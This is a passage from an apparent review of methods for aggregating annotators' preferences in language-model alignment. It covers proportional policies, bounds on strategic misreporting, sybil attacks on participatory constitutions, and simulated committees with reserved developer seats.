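Another principle may not give the campaigners much more influence over the model. Principles can conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to trade them off. A group could therefore choose a quarter of the principles and affect far more or far less than a quarter of the responses.

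*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording some conflicts in the constitution itself. If people still disagree about a provision after informed discussion, the constitution includes a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing. This preserves minority views, but the proposal lets those who train and deploy the model decide how often it should act on them.

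### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead divide the probabilities of a model's responses. They assume that each annotator strictly ranks the M possible responses to a prompt, and they group annotators by their favourite response. Ideally, a group that makes up a share w of the annotators would see its favourite with probability w.

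A random dictatorship does exactly this, and it is strategyproof. But it requires people's favourites, while the usual training data record only how often annotators prefer one response to another. Different populations can produce the same data. In one population, a third of annotators might rank a, b, c, a third might rank b, a, c, and a third might rank c, a, b. In another, two thirds might rank a, b, c and one third might rank c, b, a. In both, two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c.

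Comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is a prefers a to every other response, so their share can't exceed a's lowest win rate in any comparison. Kim and colleagues call this upper bound u and make each response's probability proportional to it:

probability of response i = u(i) / (u(1) + u(2) + … + u(M)).

| Response | Upper bound u | Probability | True share in the first population | True share in the second population |
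|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second population, the policy produces b a quarter of the time, although b is nobody's favourite. But in both populations, every group's favourite gets at least three quarters of the group's proportional share of the probability.

The paper's first new axiom, population-proportional alignment, concerns this fraction. A method satisfies it with strength α if each group's favourite has a probability of at least α times the group's share. The value of α can depend on the population but must always be above zero. Under the proposed method, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the upper bounds, because no group is larger than its bound. The developer can compute this minimum without knowing the true groups.

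With two responses, the bounds equal the true shares and α is 1. If 51% prefer one response and 49% the other, the policy divides its answers 51 to 49. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model would always produce the more popular response. So would Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), whose target is a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons.

The guarantee weakens as the number of responses, M, grows. Suppose annotators are evenly split on every pair of responses. Any policy must give some response a probability of at most 1/M, yet half the annotators might rank that response first and the other half last. So no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. With 20 responses, half the annotators might see their favourite only 5% of the time.

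The proposed method always reaches this limit. The upper bounds for any two responses add up to at most 1, because each bound is at most that response's win rate against the other. Adding these inequalities over all pairs shows that the bounds sum to at most M/2, so α is at least 2/M.

This weakness matters because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose 60% of annotators favour one answer and 40% favour another, so the policy divides its responses 60 to 40. If the first answer comes in ten nearly identical versions and annotators are evenly split between any two of them, each version has an upper bound of 0.5. Together the ten versions then get 5/5.4, or about 93%, of the probability. The 40% group's share falls to about 7%, even though no annotator's preference between the two answers has changed.

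### How far a group can exceed its share

The second new axiom, population-bounded manipulability, concerns groups that misreport. If a group with a true share w changes its answers in any way, the probability of its favourite must not exceed

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

A random dictatorship satisfies this with γ₁ = 1, which limits each group to its true share. Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies it with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5, so the cap for a group with 20% of annotators is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6.

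This is weak protection. A fifth of the annotators could get three times their share without violating the axiom, and the cap for even a tiny group is about 50%. The axiom mainly ensures that no group can take over the policy completely unless it includes everyone.

The proof also gives a tighter cap of u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the upper bound for the group's favourite. If w and u are both 0.2, the cap is 0.2, so the group can't exceed its share. If u is 0.4, the cap is a third. Since u can't exceed 1, a group of this size can't get more than about 56%.

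An example with ten annotators shows how a group can reach its tighter cap. Two annotators rank a > b > c, four rank b > a > c, two rank c > b > a, and two rank c > a > b. The first two want to make a more likely, so they falsely claim to prefer c to b.

| Response | Upper bound, honest answers | Probability | Upper bound after the lie | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 29% | 0.4 | 33% |
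| b | 0.6 | 43% | 0.4 | 33% |
| c | 0.4 | 29% | 0.4 | 33% |

The lie lowers b's win rate against c from 0.6 to 0.4. It raises c's win rate against b, but c's upper bound stays the same because c still wins only 40% of comparisons with a. When the policy rescales the bounds, a and c therefore each gain half of the probability taken from b.

Under this method, a group still reports its true favourite because it never benefits from ranking that favourite lower, which can only reduce the favourite's upper bound. Kim and colleagues show that the cap therefore holds even if all groups misreport strategically at once.

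The axiom depends only on the probability of a group's favourite, so a lie can count as a gain even when it leaves the liars worse off. In the example, the lie raises the probability of a by about 5 percentage points and lowers that of b by about 10. If the two annotators value a at 1 and c at 0, they benefit only if they value b at less than 0.5.

The axiom also doesn't measure how much a group gains by lying. If five groups of equal size have different favourite responses, but four of them rank the fifth group's favourite second, that favourite has an upper bound of 0.8 and each of the others has an upper bound of 0.2. The fifth group gets 50% with honest answers because its favourite is a popular compromise. This 50% is already the tighter cap, so the group can't gain by lying.

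With this approach, unlike the median method, the possible gain from lying does not shrink as each annotator makes more comparisons. The incentive to lie comes from having to infer favourites from pooled comparisons, and it would remain even with perfect data. Developers could use a random dictatorship instead if they could ask annotators to pick their favourite from a fixed list.

### From the formula to a trained model

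For a short list of responses, a developer can calculate every win rate directly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so Kim and colleagues train it in two phases:

1. They train a selector which, given a prompt and a response, looks for the alternative that most often beats that response. This gives an estimate of u.
2. They train the policy to match the probabilities calculated from these estimates, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

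An additional setting, β, shifts the method from proportionality towards majority preference by multiplying each upper bound u by e^(βu) before the probabilities are calculated. Setting β = 0 leaves the method unchanged. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest upper bound, which is always the response that beats every other in direct comparisons, if there is one. No method can guarantee that such a response wins and also satisfy the proportionality axiom, because in the 51-to-49 example the majority's response would have to receive all of the probability.

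Kim and colleagues first tested the formula on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They drew 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs and measured how often people would prefer the film the policy chose to one chosen at random.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proposed method, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |

The worst-served group got nearly half its proportional share under the proposed method, while RLHF and NLHF left some groups with nothing. The upper bounds averaged 0.189, which corresponds to a guaranteed α of about 0.26, considerably below the actual result. The tradeoff was a much lower win rate.

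The method was also hard to manipulate in this test. A group's best lie raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under NLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under the proposed method with β = 1. These averages are more encouraging than the cap of 60% for a group with a fifth of the annotators, though they come from only one dataset.

The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. One test was about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. The other two used prompts from a public dataset and two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. The groups disagreed in one test about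 whether answers should suit a primary school pupil or a doctoral student, and in the other about whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly.

| Test | α, proposed method with β = 0 | α, DPO | Win rate, proposed method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.088 | 0.000 | 0.616 | 0.857 |
| Level of expertise | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.761 | 0.770 |
| Style | 0.501 | 0.379 | 0.840 | 0.848 |

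The win rate here is measured against the original model. With ten colours, the exact formula guarantees an α of at least 0.2, but the trained model reached less than half of that. With two groups, the formula should give an α of 1. At the α measured in the expertise test, a group with 20% of the population would get only about 3% of the responses, barely more than under DPO.

Part of the problem may be measurement, since another model, GPT-4.1, classified the responses in the last two tests, which Kim and colleagues say introduced noise. This doesn't explain the colour test result, because they read those probabilities directly from the model. They describe the experiments as initial evidence that the method can scale, but did not report whether groups could manipulate the language models.

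### Adding fake participants

A group can also gain influence by adding fake participants, often called *sybils*. Strategyproofness does not prevent this, because it takes the list of voters as given. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) cites research that treats resistance to sybils as a core property of systems whose participants use pseudonyms.

Suppose 20 of 100 annotators favour response a. If they add 60 fake annotators who also favour it, response a has 80 supporters out of 160, and a random dictatorship produces it half the time instead of a fifth. Nobody could have achieved this by misreporting. The bound on manipulation doesn't prevent the increase, because it depends on the group's share of the enlarged population. Under the method of Kim and colleagues, the group's cap rises from 60% to 75%.

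Fake participants affect proportional and majoritarian rules differently. Suppose 100 real people all approve the same five principles for a five-principle constitution. If 25 fake participants approve only one other principle, they make up a fifth of the electorate, so a proportional rule must include that principle. Under AV, fake participants gain nothing until they match the real ones in number, but 101 of them can choose all five principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, fake participants could block principles instead. If Polis put them in their own group, they could reduce every statement's score to zero by disagreeing with everything.

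*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that an attacker who can create identities freely can easily outnumber honest voters in a majority vote. A higher threshold for changing the status quo can help if the share of fake voters is limited. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes rules that aim to stop fake voters from forcing changes that real voters oppose, while still letting real voters make changes that fake voters oppose.

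If a fifth of voters are fake, they and half the real voters make up 60% of the electorate. A change with more than 60% support must therefore have the support of most real voters. The real voters make up 80%, so they can still reach this threshold on their own. If a third of voters are fake, the threshold rises to two thirds, which is the entire real electorate. This is why the paper's rules work only when up to about a third of voters are fake. The rules also assume a status quo to fall back on, and it is unclear what that would be when a policy divides its responses among groups.

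Organisers can avoid much of the problem by choosing the participants themselves. Huang and colleagues recruited theirs through a survey company instead of letting anyone join. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses panels of raters that approximate the US adult population. An AI judge, applying a 75-clause constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*, ranked models trained with these panels above one trained on the full pool of raters. Such panels limit the influence of large numbers of similar accounts, but only if organisers can verify that the people in the pool are real and belong to the groups they claim.

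An open process may have to rely on trusted decision-makers instead. Beltoft and colleagues simulated such a process, in which 1,000 citizens propose provisions and a 50-member committee votes on them. Model developers hold half the seats, and citizens chosen by lottery hold the rest. Some citizens act in bad faith, as fake participants might, but the simulation assumes no developer does. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless.

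When bad-faith citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith. This threshold was 80% when they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, although many harmless proposals then got stuck in the queue. It was 65% when they mixed the two tactics.

These thresholds depend heavily on the developers' seats. A harmful provision needs 25 votes. In the simulation, bad-faith members vote for it 95% of the time, and honest members vote for it by mistake 15% of the time. If every citizen acts in bad faith, the provision gets 27.5 votes on average. Without the developers' seats, the committee would typically have that same balance of honest and bad-faith members if only half the citizens acted in bad faith.

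When at least three quarters of citizens used the mixed tactics, the median share of harmless provisions was zero with a quarter of the seats reserved for developers, 58% with half reserved, and 100% with three quarters reserved. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving seats leaves citizens with less real power over the constitution.
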